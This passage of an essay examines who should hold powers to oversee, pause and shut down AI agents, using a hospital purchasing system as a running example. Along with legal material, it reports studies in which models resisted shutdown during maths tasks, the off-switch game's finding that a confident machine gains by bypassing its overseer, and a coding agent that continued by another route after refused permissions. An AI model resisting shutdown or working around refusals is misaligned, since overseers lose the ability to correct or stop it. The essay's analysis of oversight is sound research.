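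The US Supreme Court had reasoned similarly in *NLRB v. Hearst Publications* (1944). Los Angeles newspapers refused to bargain with a union of "newsboys", many of them grown men who sold papers full time at fixed spots. The publishers argued that the sellers were independent contractors, so the federal labour statute, which covered "employees", didn't apply. The Court upheld the labour board's decision that they were employees. It interpreted the word in light of the problem Congress wanted to solve, and looked to "underlying economic facts" rather than older legal classifications. The Court also noted that judges applying the common-law test had reached conflicting results, which weakens the argument that traditional labels are predictable.

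Congress rejected this approach in 1947. It amended the statute to exclude independent contractors and restore the common-law test, which depends largely on who has the right to control how the work gets done.

In *Nationwide v. Darden* (1992), the Supreme Court adopted the common-law test of who is an employee for pensions as well. Robert Darden, who sold insurance for Nationwide, lost his retirement benefits after he started selling for its competitors. He sued under a federal statute that protects "employees", which it defines as individuals employed by an employer. The Court called that definition circular. The appeals court had relied instead on the statute's purpose, and had given weight to whether Darden expected to receive benefits. Justice Souter, writing for a unanimous Court, replied that this argument was circular too, because Darden's entitlement under the statute depended on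 whether he was an employee in the first place. Souter admitted that the common-law test was not very precise, but said employers would generally know the facts it depended on.

These cases decided who got wages, pensions and union recognition, not who had the power to stop something. They support the functional view in that Lord Leggatt could explain why drivers should count as workers, while there was no such explanation in Uber's wording. But the American cases show that judges are not always free to reason this way, because a legislature can choose the older category and require them to apply it. Congress had reasons for its choice in 1947, so the category still had a justification, but judges could not replace it with their own.

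The meaning of "employee" also varies by statute. The Court in *Darden* noted that the federal minimum-wage statute defines employment more broadly than the pension statute, so the same person could be an employee for wages and a contractor for pensions.

### The case for labels

Suppose a pharmacist on the night shift sees the purchasing system order a pallet of the wrong drug. She can act if the law lets an account holder stop its own tool, but if the law gives that power to whoever best serves the purposes of oversight, she has to guess how a judge will weigh everyone's interests a year later. The vendor's helpline staff also need to know whether to obey her, and it would be unfair to penalise them for breaking a rule that nobody could have worked out in advance.

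Frederick Schauer, an American legal philosopher, defended this sort of rule in *Playing by the Rules* (1991). In his example, a restaurant owner bans dogs after one annoys the customers. The ban fits its purpose badly because it keeps out quiet dogs and lets in noisy children. But if the doorman could admit any dog he thought would behave, customers wouldn't know what to expect, and the doorman would have the power to decide. Schauer accepted that following rules sometimes gives the wrong result, but argued that it can still be worthwhile.

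Labels also help with cases that nobody planned for. Brożek imagines an islander who kills an animal that isn't a totem but is the only source of the chief's meat. No rule covers this, but the elders know that killing a totem animal and eating the chief's food both make a person tû-tû, so they would probably order the ceremony. Brożek argues that legislators who wanted to regulate intellectual property could similarly adapt the rules of ownership instead of writing entirely new ones. If the hospital's contract doesn't mention the vendor's subcontractors, a court that treats the vendor as an agent can apply the existing rules on subagents. Brożek adds that connected rules are easier to learn and apply than a long list of separate ones.

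Finally, categories can limit officials. A regulator that may stop any system "when oversight requires it" might decide that oversight requires stopping the systems of firms it dislikes. Nino gives a much graver example from Argentina, where he lived. Under the military regime of 1976 to 1983, lawyers invoked rights that the regime's own legal system recognised, and courts sometimes ordered the release of people the regime had unjustly detained. The regime still killed at least 9,000 people, so the protection was limited. But judges who wouldn't openly question the regime's purposes could sometimes apply a right that was already in law.

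### Labels as defaults

Someone who holds the functional view can accept most of this by treating a label as a rebuttable default, which applies until somebody shows good reason to depart from it. Courts already use such defaults. In many countries they presume that a person missing for seven years is dead, but the presumption fails if the person turns up.

For the purchasing system, the default might be that the hospital, as account holder, may stop and restart it. The vendor could rebut part of this default by showing that a sudden stop would erase the record of drugs already on their way, so the hospital should use a slower shutdown procedure. Wu's presumption about shopping assistants works similarly, because a website can defeat it by showing that the provider was acting for itself.

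If a default stops applying when its purpose is missing, the defender of labels must admit that the purpose justified the right and that the word alone never did. The functionalist must stop deciding every case afresh and accept some bad results, because a default that anyone can defeat by suggesting a better purpose is no more use to the night pharmacist than having no default.

They can still disagree about how strong the default should be and when anyone may challenge it. If the vendor can challenge a shutdown only afterwards, the pharmacist can stop the order tonight and the hospital can argue about it later. But if the vendor can insist on a hearing first, the pallet will arrive before she can stop the order, even though she may have the same formal right to do so.

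### Status, attribution and governance

Some of the dispute arises because people expect one label to answer several questions. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) separates three of them. Status concerns whether a system is a legal person with rights. Attribution concerns who is treated as having intended the system's conduct and as responsible for it. Governance covers the liability rules, regulation and insurance that manage the risks. A court can decide attribution without deciding status. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a lawsuit over the death of a 14-year-old who had used a chatbot. A federal court in Florida let several claims about the product's design go ahead without first deciding whether the chatbot was conscious or a person.

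Gervais and Nay consider the objection that treating software's conduct as intentional and attaching liability to it makes the software a person under another name. They reply that attribution varies between areas of law, so conduct might count as intentional in a claim for damages but not in a prosecution. The responsibility also falls on a human or a company. When an appeals court treated TikTok's recommendations as expressive conduct, it attributed that conduct to TikTok, not to the algorithm. And attribution doesn't allow software to own property or sue. The reply is persuasive, but Gervais and Nay probably overstate the contrast with legal status when they describe that status as a complete bundle that applies across the law unless a statute limits it, since a Roman slave could make contracts that bound a master without having the other capacities of a free person.

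Gervais and Nay would decide when conduct should count as intentional by looking at how independently the system acts, whether it persists when things go wrong, whether its design invites trust, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and where people use it. Lee and colleagues caution that these factors are not yet a recognised legal test.

Gervais and Nay tested persistence by asking an AI agent to build a web server with a login system while they introduced faults such as missing software and blocked file permissions. In fifty trials, the agent often changed its method and sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal. They think courts infer purpose from this kind of behaviour. Fifty trials of one programming task are thin evidence about AI agents in general. If the result holds more widely, it matters for the power to stop an AI system as well as for intent. If a hospital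 blocks one supplier's website, for example, its purchasing system may treat the block as a fault and look for gloves elsewhere.

Who may stop a system is a question of governance. Gervais and Nay discuss logs, version records and reviews after incidents under that heading, but not who may shut a system down. Their distinction still implies that a court could treat the glove order as the hospital's act without making the hospital the only party that may halt the system. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes the abstract of a paper by Rajagopalan that also moves away from status. Rajagopalan argues that legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient for governing AI agents, and that the real question is enforcement.

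### When nobody can separate the human from the machine

Mukherjee and Chang think neither "tool" nor "person" fits AI agents well, because the law of civil wrongs is designed for tools that somebody controls and people who answer for themselves. In their example, a user asks an AI agent for a report on market trends, and the agent launches other agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the software. The user asked for nothing unlawful, and the developer can say it supplied a general-purpose product.

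In earlier work, they proposed a principle they call functional equivalence. Where nobody can separate the human's contribution from the AI system's, the law should treat the two as equivalent when it allocates rights and responsibility. This is a practical default and doesn't imply that software has the moral standing of a person. For the hospital's order, a court could decide which organisation should pay without working out how much came from a vague instruction and how much from the model. That would save a lot of expensive argument, but the court would still need a reason to choose between the hospital, the vendor and the developer.

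*Operational Agency* proposes using features of an AI system as evidence about the people behind it. It treats the system's pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent, its ability to predict results as a proxy for foresight, and its safety features as a proxy for the care its makers took. A diagram then traces how developers, deployers, users and other AI systems influenced the outcome. This could help the hospital find out whether the vendor's settings or the supplier's website led to the order. But the method applies after the harm, so it can't establish whether the pharmacist may stop the next order.

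Mukherjee and Chang also warn that blame can fall on the nearest human, regardless of how much that person controlled. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors declined to charge the company but charged the safety driver, who had looked away from the road and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver could have braked, but Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. The night pharmacist could be in a similar position if the hospital gives her an off switch and a court then treats her ability to stop the system as responsibility for what it did.

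## What is oversight for, and what does each purpose require?

An off switch is useful to the night pharmacist only if she can tell when to press it, and that depends on why the hospital gave it to her. The hospital might want her to catch wrong orders, keep the system within its budget, or take the blame. On the functional view, her rights should follow from the purpose, so anyone who holds that view has to name the purposes and work out what each one requires.

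*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) argues that policymakers often put a person into an automated process without asking what that person can usefully do there. It distinguishes nine roles. The person might correct mistakes, take over in an emergency, give reasons for decisions, protect the dignity of the people affected, or carry the legal responsibility. The person might also slow the process down, help users deal with the system, keep a job that would otherwise disappear, or serve as proof that a human took part.

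For the hospital, oversight has five main purposes: catching errors, keeping the system within its authority, making someone answerable, giving affected people a hearing, and keeping the ability to correct or replace a system whose aims may be wrong. The last requires more than the ability to take over in an emergency, because a system can pursue the wrong aim for months without any apparent emergency.

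### What an overseer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat reducing risk as the main aim of oversight. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions. She needs causal power to change what the system does or what follows from it. She needs epistemic access, meaning she knows enough to see a risk and how to reduce it. She needs self-control, which includes staying alert, to choose a course of action and carry it out. She also needs fitting intentions, because someone who doesn't care about the risk won't reduce it.

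The power an overseer needs depends on the job. A worker beside a factory robot may need a stop button, but someone who reviews a program's recommendations about university applicants may only need to be able to ignore them. A stop button gives the overseer no power if it is broken or leaves the vendor's servers running.

An overseer needs time and independence to meet Sterz and colleagues' conditions, although they don't list either separately. If the supplier ships within ten minutes, the pharmacist has no power over an order that she reads an hour later. A purchasing manager whose bonus depends on savings may not want to question a suspiciously cheap drug. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that more satisfying work could improve overseers' intentions, but says that designers may not be able to prevent poor oversight by people with conflicting interests.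 The hospital can address that by choosing an overseer whose bonus doesn't depend on savings.

### Five purposes

To catch an error such as the wrong strength of a drug, the pharmacist has to see the order alongside the hospital's stock and its patients' needs. She must also be able to change that order before the supplier ships it, without halting the others. She doesn't need much independence from the purchasing department, because it also wants the right drug.

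Keeping the system within its authority takes less medical knowledge. The overseer has to know what the hospital has allowed, and can then refuse an order for the right drug if the hospital hasn't approved the supplier. Software can do much of this faster than a person. For example, the hospital's bank can automatically reject any payment above 50,000 euros. Independence matters more here, because a vendor that earns a commission on each order shouldn't be able to raise the limit.

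Oversight meant to make someone answerable happens mostly after the event. An investigator needs complete records, the power to demand explanations and impose consequences, and perhaps several months. She must also be independent of the people she investigates, so the vendor shouldn't hold the only copy of the logs. She rarely needs to stop the system. It matters more that the person held answerable could have prevented the harm. *Humans Outside the Loop* argues that contracts limiting liability distance AI companies from the harm their products cause, and proposes moving liability from the humans in the loop to the humans outside it.

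A hearing is for the people a decision affects. Suppose the purchasing system drops a small supplier from the approved list. The supplier needs to know that it was dropped and why, and it needs a reviewer who didn't make the original decision and can reverse it. European law gives people a "right to obtain human intervention" in some automated decisions, but Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* notes that there is no guidance on how to judge the quality of the review. *How AI Can Learn From the Law* proposes bringing in human experts only when somebody appeals. That would suit the supplier, who can probably wait a week, but not a patient whose medicine runs out tomorrow.

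The fifth purpose requires reviewing many orders together. If the vendor trained the system to avoid shortages, it might have learned to hoard dressings. Each order would be within the limit and look sensible, so the pharmacist would approve them all. Someone has to compare months of orders, perhaps across several hospitals, and be able to halt every copy of the system, change it or do without it. That person should be independent of the vendor and should not have to rely on the system's own account of what it is doing.

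### Does human oversight work?

In 2022 Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, reviewed 41 policies on human oversight from around the world. According to Sterz and colleagues' summary, the policies called for limits on fully automated decisions and stressed human discretion. But Green found little evidence that people could do what the policies expected of them. Crootof and colleagues draw on his catalogue of failures, in which overseers approve decisions without really checking them, defer too readily to machines, lose skills they no longer practise, and follow or reject a machine's advice in biased ways. It is also odd to ask people to monitor a system built to outperform them. Green wanted institutions to show that people could provide effective oversight before anyone relied on it.

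The two crashes of Boeing's 737 Max, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, show what can happen when an overseer lacks information. Boeing at first blamed the pilots, but investigators found a design flaw in the automated flight-control system. They also found that Boeing had misled the US regulator about it, so the pilots' training materials left out important facts. Boeing had considered and rejected a warning light for failures of the system. The pilots wanted to avoid crashing and had controls available, but they lacked the knowledge to use them. Crootof and colleagues therefore recommend regulating the whole arrangement of people, software and training.

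Some of the evidence is encouraging. Sterz and colleagues cite cases in which operators did find a machine's errors. They also describe experiments in which people chose more accurately when software first narrowed the full list of answers to a few that almost certainly included the right one.

An experiment suggests that this kind of help can go too far. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people watched videos from a delivery drone that ran into ten critical situations. They had a few seconds to choose among six actions, but for some participants a simulated AI had greyed out unsafe options, leaving four, two or only one. In the last round, every action led to a crash so that everyone experienced a failure.

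People given a single option made better decisions than people given several, but felt less responsible for the crash. They didn't hold the AI's developer any more responsible. Having two or four options rather than six made no clear difference to how well people decided or how responsible they felt. Participants could reject every option, but hardly anyone did. These were members of the public in a simulation, so trained staff might behave differently. Still, a hospital that shows the pharmacist only an "approve" button should not expect her to feel that the decision was hers.

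Other people may hold her responsible anyway. Like Mukherjee and Chang, the legal scholar Melanie Fink has warned that overseers may do little more than absorb blame. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that the law should assign responsibility according to what each arrangement lets the overseer do. Sterz and colleagues think that power, knowledge and self-control are together sufficient for moral responsibility, so an overseer whom it would be unfair to blame probably isn't an effective overseer either.

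### How software practitioners grant permissions

Software developers already supervise AI agents every day by answering coding assistants' requests for permission to run commands, change files and use other systems. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions.

Their answers depended mostly on what could go wrong. Nearly all (98%) were more willing to let an agent read something than to grant other kinds of access, and 82% were more willing to grant permissions in an isolated environment. 69% were less willing to let it delete files, and 62% would never give it sensitive data. Most (67%) were less likely to allow a request for an action that didn't fit the task. Interviewees also cared whether they could undo the damage. These criteria are sensible, and people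 can apply them without deciding which legal category the agent belongs to.

Applying the criteria hundreds of times is harder. Just under half of the respondents said they read requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved by default. A third admitted they had become less careful over time, and the true figure may be higher because people tend to flatter themselves in surveys. One interviewee said that after a while, "I stopped caring". Salerno and colleagues cite a finding that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, approve 93% of its requests. Most of those requests may be harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness.

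An experiment by Yan, described by Salerno and colleagues, gives reason for caution about the obvious remedy of letting people write rules in advance. It compared three ways for 113 people to supervise a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules that people wrote themselves stopped fewer overreaching actions than approving each action individually or having another AI model review them. One reason may be that participants set most of their rules to "ask", which sent the decision back to a person in the middle of the work. People then explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions.

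Even a refusal can be unclear. An interviewee turned down several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued the task another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new method respected the refusals. If the pharmacist rejects an order from one unapproved supplier, she probably means that the system shouldn't use any of them, and she needs a way to tell it that.

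### The off-switch game

The studies so far concern what overseers do. The fifth purpose also raises the question of why a system would let itself be overseen, since a system with a goal is usually more likely to reach it if nobody switches it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analysed this question with a simple model of one machine and one human.

The machine is trying to do what is best for the human but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the machine off.

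Suppose the purchasing system could order a cheaper substitute for a drug. The substitute has a 0.6 probability of suiting the patients, which would be worth +10, and a 0.4 probability of not suiting them, which would be worth −20. If the system orders it without approval, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. If the system switches itself off, the value is 0. If it waits for a pharmacist who always knows the right answer, she allows the good order and stops the bad one, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. Waiting is the best choice because the pharmacist has information that the system lacks.

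Now suppose she makes mistakes, stopping good orders and allowing bad ones at the same rate *e*. Waiting is then worth 6 × (1 − *e*) − 8 × *e*, or 6 − 14*e*. With an error rate of 10%, waiting is worth 4.6, still much better than the alternatives. Its value falls below 0 if she is wrong more than 3 times in 7, and the system then does better to stay off. If she decides by tossing a coin, waiting is worth −1. A constant error rate is a simplification, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume instead that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake.

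The result is more worrying if the order is probably a good one. With a 0.8 probability of +10 and a 0.2 probability of −20, acting at once is worth 4 and waiting is worth 8 − 12*e*, so the system does better by going ahead without the pharmacist once she is wrong more than a third of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. If the system is certain what the human wants, any chance of human error is a reason to bypass her.

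None of these calculations contains a term for legal status, so the values stay the same whether a court calls the system an agent, a tool or a person. They do change if the pharmacist gets better information or the system becomes less confident. This is a good argument for the functional view, but it is limited because the model starts with a single human who already has the switch. It therefore can't show whether the pharmacist, the vendor or the supplier should have it. The model also measures value only to that human. If the hospital has the switch, the supplier's wasted dressings count only as much as the hospital cares about them.

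The model has other limits, some of which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out. It covers a single decision, in which switching off does no harm, and the human is the machine's only source of information about what she wants. A machine that could learn more elsewhere might have a reason to disable the switch, find out, and decide for itself. A machine that is too uncertain about what she wants is also not very useful. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends the analysis to people with limited reasoning ability, and finds that the machine then leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain about what they want. The paper leaves repeated interactions for later work, although a purchasing system would deal with the same pharmacist every night.

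The model's largest assumption is that the machine is trying to do what is best for the human. People want an off switch partly in case that assumption is false. So the model explains why a well-designed system would defer, but it doesn't show that any existing system is designed that way.

### What developers ask of their models

Two developers have published descriptions of how their models should behave, and both call for deference. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in 2026, tells the model not to undermine appropriate human oversight. The main reason it gives is that training is imperfect, so a model could have harmful values without knowing it, and people need to be able to notice and correct this. The model may object openly but shouldn't resist by deception or sabotage. This closely matches the fifth purpose, and the reasoning resembles that of the off-switch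 game.

OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on authority. It sets out a "chain of command" in which OpenAI's rules come first, followed by the instructions of a business that builds on the model, and then those of the business's users. It also prohibits the model from adopting goals of its own, such as avoiding shutdown.

Neither company's case for deference depends on whether the model is a legal agent or a tool. But both companies give themselves the highest authority over the model, and their reasons only partly justify this. A developer that may have trained a model badly has good grounds for keeping the power to correct it, but that doesn't give it any special claim to decide which gloves the hospital buys. The documents also don't legally bind the hospital or its suppliers, and a model may not behave as its developer intended.

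### When a system shouldn't simply stop

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that whether a system should shut down when someone with authority tells it to depends on the circumstances, and defines the problem as designing a system that shuts down on request in specified circumstances. Thorstad also rejects the common requirement that a system should never try to bring about its own shutdown. If its actions were about to cause a catastrophe, it might be good for the system to encourage people to switch it off.

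Thorstad is mainly interested in whether AI systems would resist shutdown in a catastrophe, and he finds the evidence thin. In the most thorough study he discusses, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, all from 2025, kept working in 88% to 95% of runs. When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown requests, the figure fell to 2% or less for two of them but only to 72% for the third, xAI's Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three models by telling them exactly how to shut themselves down.

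Thorstad is right that a maths exercise is little evidence about catastrophes. But it would be bad enough for a hospital if a system stopped only when someone worded the instruction well, because a tired pharmacist may not do so.

An adapted version of the off-switch game shows why circumstances matter. Suppose the order for the substitute drug is already under way, and halting it causes a loss of 5 because the hospital has cancelled its usual delivery. A perfect overseer is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4 instead of 6. If halting causes a loss of more than 20, she should let even the bad order finish and deal with the consequences afterwards.

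Leaving that judgement to the system would be risky, because a system with the wrong aims could always claim that this was a bad moment to stop. People should decide in advance which tasks it may finish after a stop command, and how long it may take.

### Oversight rights for the purchasing system

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU's AI Act has no legal category of "agent". It argues that the rules for an AI agent depend on the agent's field, its actions and whose rights those actions affect, and it advises the agent's provider to start by listing all of these. The hospital could do the same. Its system reads stock levels, chooses products, commits money and cancels deliveries, and it affects patients, suppliers and staff.

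The system can read stock levels freely, because that does little harm. It can place routine orders with approved suppliers up to its limit. It should need a person's approval to use a new supplier or order a substitute drug, since a person is likely to have relevant information that the system lacks. It should never be able to change its own limits. The hospital should enforce the strictest of these rules through its bank and its passwords, so that they hold even if the model fails to follow its instructions. Most rules should simply allow or refuse an action, because each approval request adds to those already waiting for the pharmacist.

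The pharmacist can't read every order, and the hospital bought the system so that nobody would have to. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that the AI Act's oversight provisions, including the Article 14 duty to design high-risk systems for human oversight, seem ill-suited to systems that companies intend to run largely without people. The pharmacist should review unusual orders and a small random sample of ordinary ones. Somebody outside the purchasing department should check the overall pattern of orders every month, since that is where hoarding would show up.

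She should be able to cancel a single order, pause new orders while existing ones go ahead, or shut the system down completely when nobody trusts it to do anything.

The most dangerous moment for a shutdown is halfway through a change of supplier. Suppose the system has cancelled next week's insulin from the old supplier and hasn't yet ordered from the new one. If the pharmacist shuts it down now, the hospital has no insulin on the way, and she may not be able to see that on the screen. A pause should therefore let the system complete such a pair of steps or reverse the first. In a full shutdown, the system can't be trusted to do either, so it needs to have already listed any unfinished steps somewhere staff can reach without it.

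| Right | Who should hold it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Set permissions | The hospital; the vendor and developer can add safety limits | Nobody who profits from larger orders can loosen them |
| See what the system does | The pharmacist for current orders; an independent reviewer for the full record | Suppliers and patients see the decisions that affect them |
| Override a decision | The pharmacist for medicines; buyers for other goods | A contract with a supplier may still bind the hospital |
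| Stop the system | Any pharmacist or buyer for a pause; a senior manager for a full shutdown; the vendor or developer for a dangerous fault | Whoever stops it must alert the staff who handle unfinished orders |
| Restart it | A purchasing manager after an ordinary error; an independent reviewer if its aims are in doubt | The vendor can't restart it alone |

This arrangement isn't current law, and it leaves some people without the power to shut the system down. The supplier with the wasted dressings gets an explanation and a review, but it can't stop the hospital's purchasing because it can't see what patients need and would benefit from continued orders. A patient has a stronger claim to urgent help, and the quickest route is through a doctor who can call the pharmacist. The vendor can stop the system over a dangerous fault but not over an unpaid invoice, since stopping it to settle a billing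 dispute would serve none of the five purposes.

The pharmacist also needs protection. If she pauses the system in good faith and the hospital loses a discount, the hospital should bear the loss. Otherwise she will learn to wait until she is certain, and by then the supplier may have shipped.

### Grading systems by autonomy

Working all this out for every system would take a long time, so several proposals would sort systems into grades instead. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief, sets out five levels for AI agents, from those that do narrow tasks under close supervision to those that decide for themselves what to do and when. The levels draw on British law for self-driving cars, which protects the person in the driving seat from criminal liability for the way the car drives itself. By analogy, users would mostly remain responsible at levels 1 to 3, and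 responsibility would shift towards developers at levels 4 and 5.

These levels are labels, but better ones than "agent" or "tool", because they summarise facts about who controls the system. However, a system's level can change with little change in control. Suppose the vendor adds an "approve" button to a level 4 purchasing system. The hospital now signs off each order, so the system might drop to level 3 and more of the liability might move to the hospital. But if the pharmacist clicks the button two hundred times a night, she has little more control than before. The levels also leave out what is at stake. A system that buys paper clips without supervision is more autonomous than one that buys chemotherapy drugs with approval, but the hospital should worry more about the one buying drugs.

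Interface acknowledges that there is no reliable way yet to measure how autonomous an agent is, and that people might use highly autonomous agents carelessly if they expected to escape liability. The brief is mainly about who pays for harm. A user's power to stop an agent might well have to increase as their liability decreases, since a user who can't supervise each step has more need of a way to halt the whole task.

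Ning and Ding (2026), in *Beyond Tools and Persons*, go further towards the classification view. They object that the AI Act regulates systems by what they do rather than what they are, and would decide what kind of entity a system is before choosing the rules for it. They score systems on computing, physical embodiment, social relationships and thinking, and sort them into three tiers. "Confined Actors", such as industrial robot arms, would come under stricter product law. "Socially-Aware Interactors", such as companion robots, would gain limited rights, including protection against arbitrary deactivation. "CPST-Integrated Agents", which are deeply involved in all four dimensions, would have a qualified form of legal personhood.

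The purchasing system probably belongs in the lowest tier today. But the scheme gives extra weight to social relationships, and Ning and Ding put autonomous customer agents in the middle tier. If the vendor gave the system a name and a friendly voice, and buyers and suppliers came to rely on it, it could become a candidate for protection against shutdown. The patients would need insulin just as much, and the pharmacist would have the same reasons to stop a bad order.

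The middle tier addresses a real concern. Ning and Ding cite research in which people became attached to social robots within weeks and were distressed when the robots were withdrawn. They base the protection on the robot's social role, not on any inner life. But if the aim is to spare an elderly patient distress, the patient should have the claim, which could be to notice, a gradual withdrawal or a replacement. Protecting the robot from deactivation could even harm the patient, for instance if the robot developed a fault and the care home had to argue about its status before turning it off.

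### Who ranks the purposes?

Deriving rights from purposes works well when the purposes agree, but they often conflict. In the drone experiment, participants left with one option made the best decisions but felt the least responsible, so a hospital might have to choose between catching errors and keeping its staff answerable. A hearing for the supplier takes time that a patient may not have. Full records help an investigator but may also reveal patients' data and suppliers' prices to more people.

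Sterz and colleagues choose reducing risk as the main objective, and acknowledge that others could start from accuracy, human autonomy or liability. They see no inherent conflict between those objectives and their own account. In the hospital, though, the choice of objective affects who gets the switch. The pharmacist should have it if the aim is to reduce risk to patients, but the finance director has a good claim if the aim is to control spending. The functional view can explain why either would be a reasonable choice, but choosing between them requires a further judgement about which aim matters more.

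The law of agency already ranks the principal's wishes above most other interests, so someone who holds the classification view could argue that the legal category settles whose interests come first. But that ranking was made for human agents, who can notice that a patient is in danger and call someone. It may still be right for a purchasing system, though that would have to be argued on the merits.

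The ranking also has to exist before the emergency, because the pharmacist can't settle it at night. A contract between the hospital and the vendor could rank their own interests, but neither has much reason to protect the supplier, and patients don't help negotiate it. A legislature or regulator is better placed to decide for people outside the contract, although it may know less about how the system works.

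The hardest conflict is probably between the developer and the hospital. The developer might discover that its model has been steering orders in hundreds of hospitals and want to switch it off everywhere at once. But this hospital has only two days of insulin and no other way to order more. The developer knows the model better than the hospital does, but knows less about the patients. If the hospital had kept an extra week of insulin and a paper order form, the developer could switch off the model tonight without putting anyone at risk, though someone would still have to decide who pays for the extra insulin.

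## What do existing laws attach stopping powers to?

Few laws cover when a developer may or must switch off a model that hundreds of hospitals use. Laws on stopping other machines are much older. In 1893 the US Congress required interstate trains to have brakes that the driver could work from the engine, and escalators now have a stop button that anyone may press, not just the owner.

Perez (2026) argues in *The Law of Stop* that a law on stopping has to settle what can technically be stopped, who may stop it, what evidence justifies stopping it, and whose knowledge counts. These questions are easy to answer for an escalator, because the button stops the whole machine, anyone may press it, and nobody needs training to recognise a trapped passenger. Yet in February 2026, passengers at a station near Boston walked past the button while a man was caught in an escalator for more than twenty minutes,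 and he died ten days later.

Other machines are harder to stop safely. Halting a chemical plant abruptly can cause the leak its operators fear, so trained staff have to shut it down in sequence. Stopping a train affects the trains behind it. Perez thinks AI agents combine these difficulties and add another, because a capable system may work around an attempt to stop it.

Perez's questions are also a fair test of the classification view. If a system's legal category settles who may stop it, the answers in statutes should depend on whether the law treats the system as an agent, a tool or something else.

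### The EU's AI Act

Two provisions of the AI Act deal directly with stopping a running system. Article 14(4)(e) requires the provider, here the vendor, to design the system so that the people overseeing it can bring it to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar. Article 26(5) requires the hospital to suspend its use of the system and inform the vendor and the national authority if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk.

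Both provisions apply only to systems labelled "high-risk", which isn't one of the labels lawyers usually argue about. A system is high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products, or if its maker intends it for a use in one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. Nannini and colleagues show that similar software can be classified differently. An AI agent that screens job applicants is high-risk, but one that checks invoices and triggers payments usually isn't, unless it assesses people's creditworthiness.

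The purchasing system looks more like the invoice agent. If so, Article 14 doesn't require the vendor to fit a stop button and Article 26 doesn't require the hospital to suspend the system, even though a mistake could leave patients without insulin. This is a weakness of attaching duties to a category, even one that legislators drew up with risk in mind. Nobody has to comply with either article yet. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

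National authorities can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a risky system, and can act themselves if the company doesn't. They can also demand changes to a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous. However, they have no power over the stop button, and the company may get up to 15 working days to correct a system. A hospital with two days of insulin could run out before then.

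The European Commission has a different power over the developer. It can require the provider of a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task) to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. This power could apply to the model behind the purchasing system whether or not the hospital's use is high-risk.

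Perez also points out that duties under the Act can move to a company less able to carry them out. If the vendor's system were high-risk and the hospital put its own name on it, the hospital would take on the provider's duties unless a contract allocated them differently. The vendor would still run the servers, but the Act wouldn't make it promise to help with a shutdown. Under Article 25, it would mainly owe the hospital information and technical help in showing that the system meets the Act's requirements.

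A hospital with a clear duty to suspend use of an AI system must still notice the risk first, and it has to rely on the vendor's instructions to do so. A pharmacist who sees the system stockpiling dressings may find nothing in those instructions that helps her judge whether it is malfunctioning.

### Korea's emergency shutdown

Article 60 of South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization lets the head of any central government agency ask a developer, provider or user to activate an "emergency shutdown" if this is necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. Whoever receives the request must comply unless they have good cause not to. This law comes closer to the functional view because the power depends on danger to people, and an official can use it without first establishing whose agent or tool the system is.

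If the purchasing system were in Korea, the health minister could ask the developer to switch off the model. The developer might argue that it had good cause to delay because a hospital was about to run out of insulin. The exception for good cause is sensible, but people could easily disagree in an emergency about whether it applies.

The statute does less to ensure that companies and agencies are prepared. The science minister can recommend that companies build an emergency shutdown function, but companies don't have to build one, so a company might receive a request it can't carry out. And because the power to make the request is open to every agency, the statute doesn't require any of them to be ready to use it. Perez doubts that the power would work in an emergency.

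A newer Korean statute on AI, in force since January 2026, lets the science minister order a company to stop breaching its safety duties, but only after an investigation. The statute mentions emergency shutdown once, in a provision that funds research into how to implement such a shutdown.

### Kill functions in financial trading

Financial regulators attach stopping powers to an activity, such as algorithmic trading. EU law defines this as trading in which a computer decides details such as the timing, price or size of an order with little or no human involvement. Under a 2017 regulation, an investment firm that trades this way must have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue it is connected to. The firm must also be able to trace each order to the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible.

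The firm's compliance staff must either have access to the kill function or be in constant contact with someone who does. This matters because traders' bonuses may depend on the orders. Exchanges need a kill function too, for example to cancel a firm's orders when the firm can't do so itself or after a regulator has suspended the firm.

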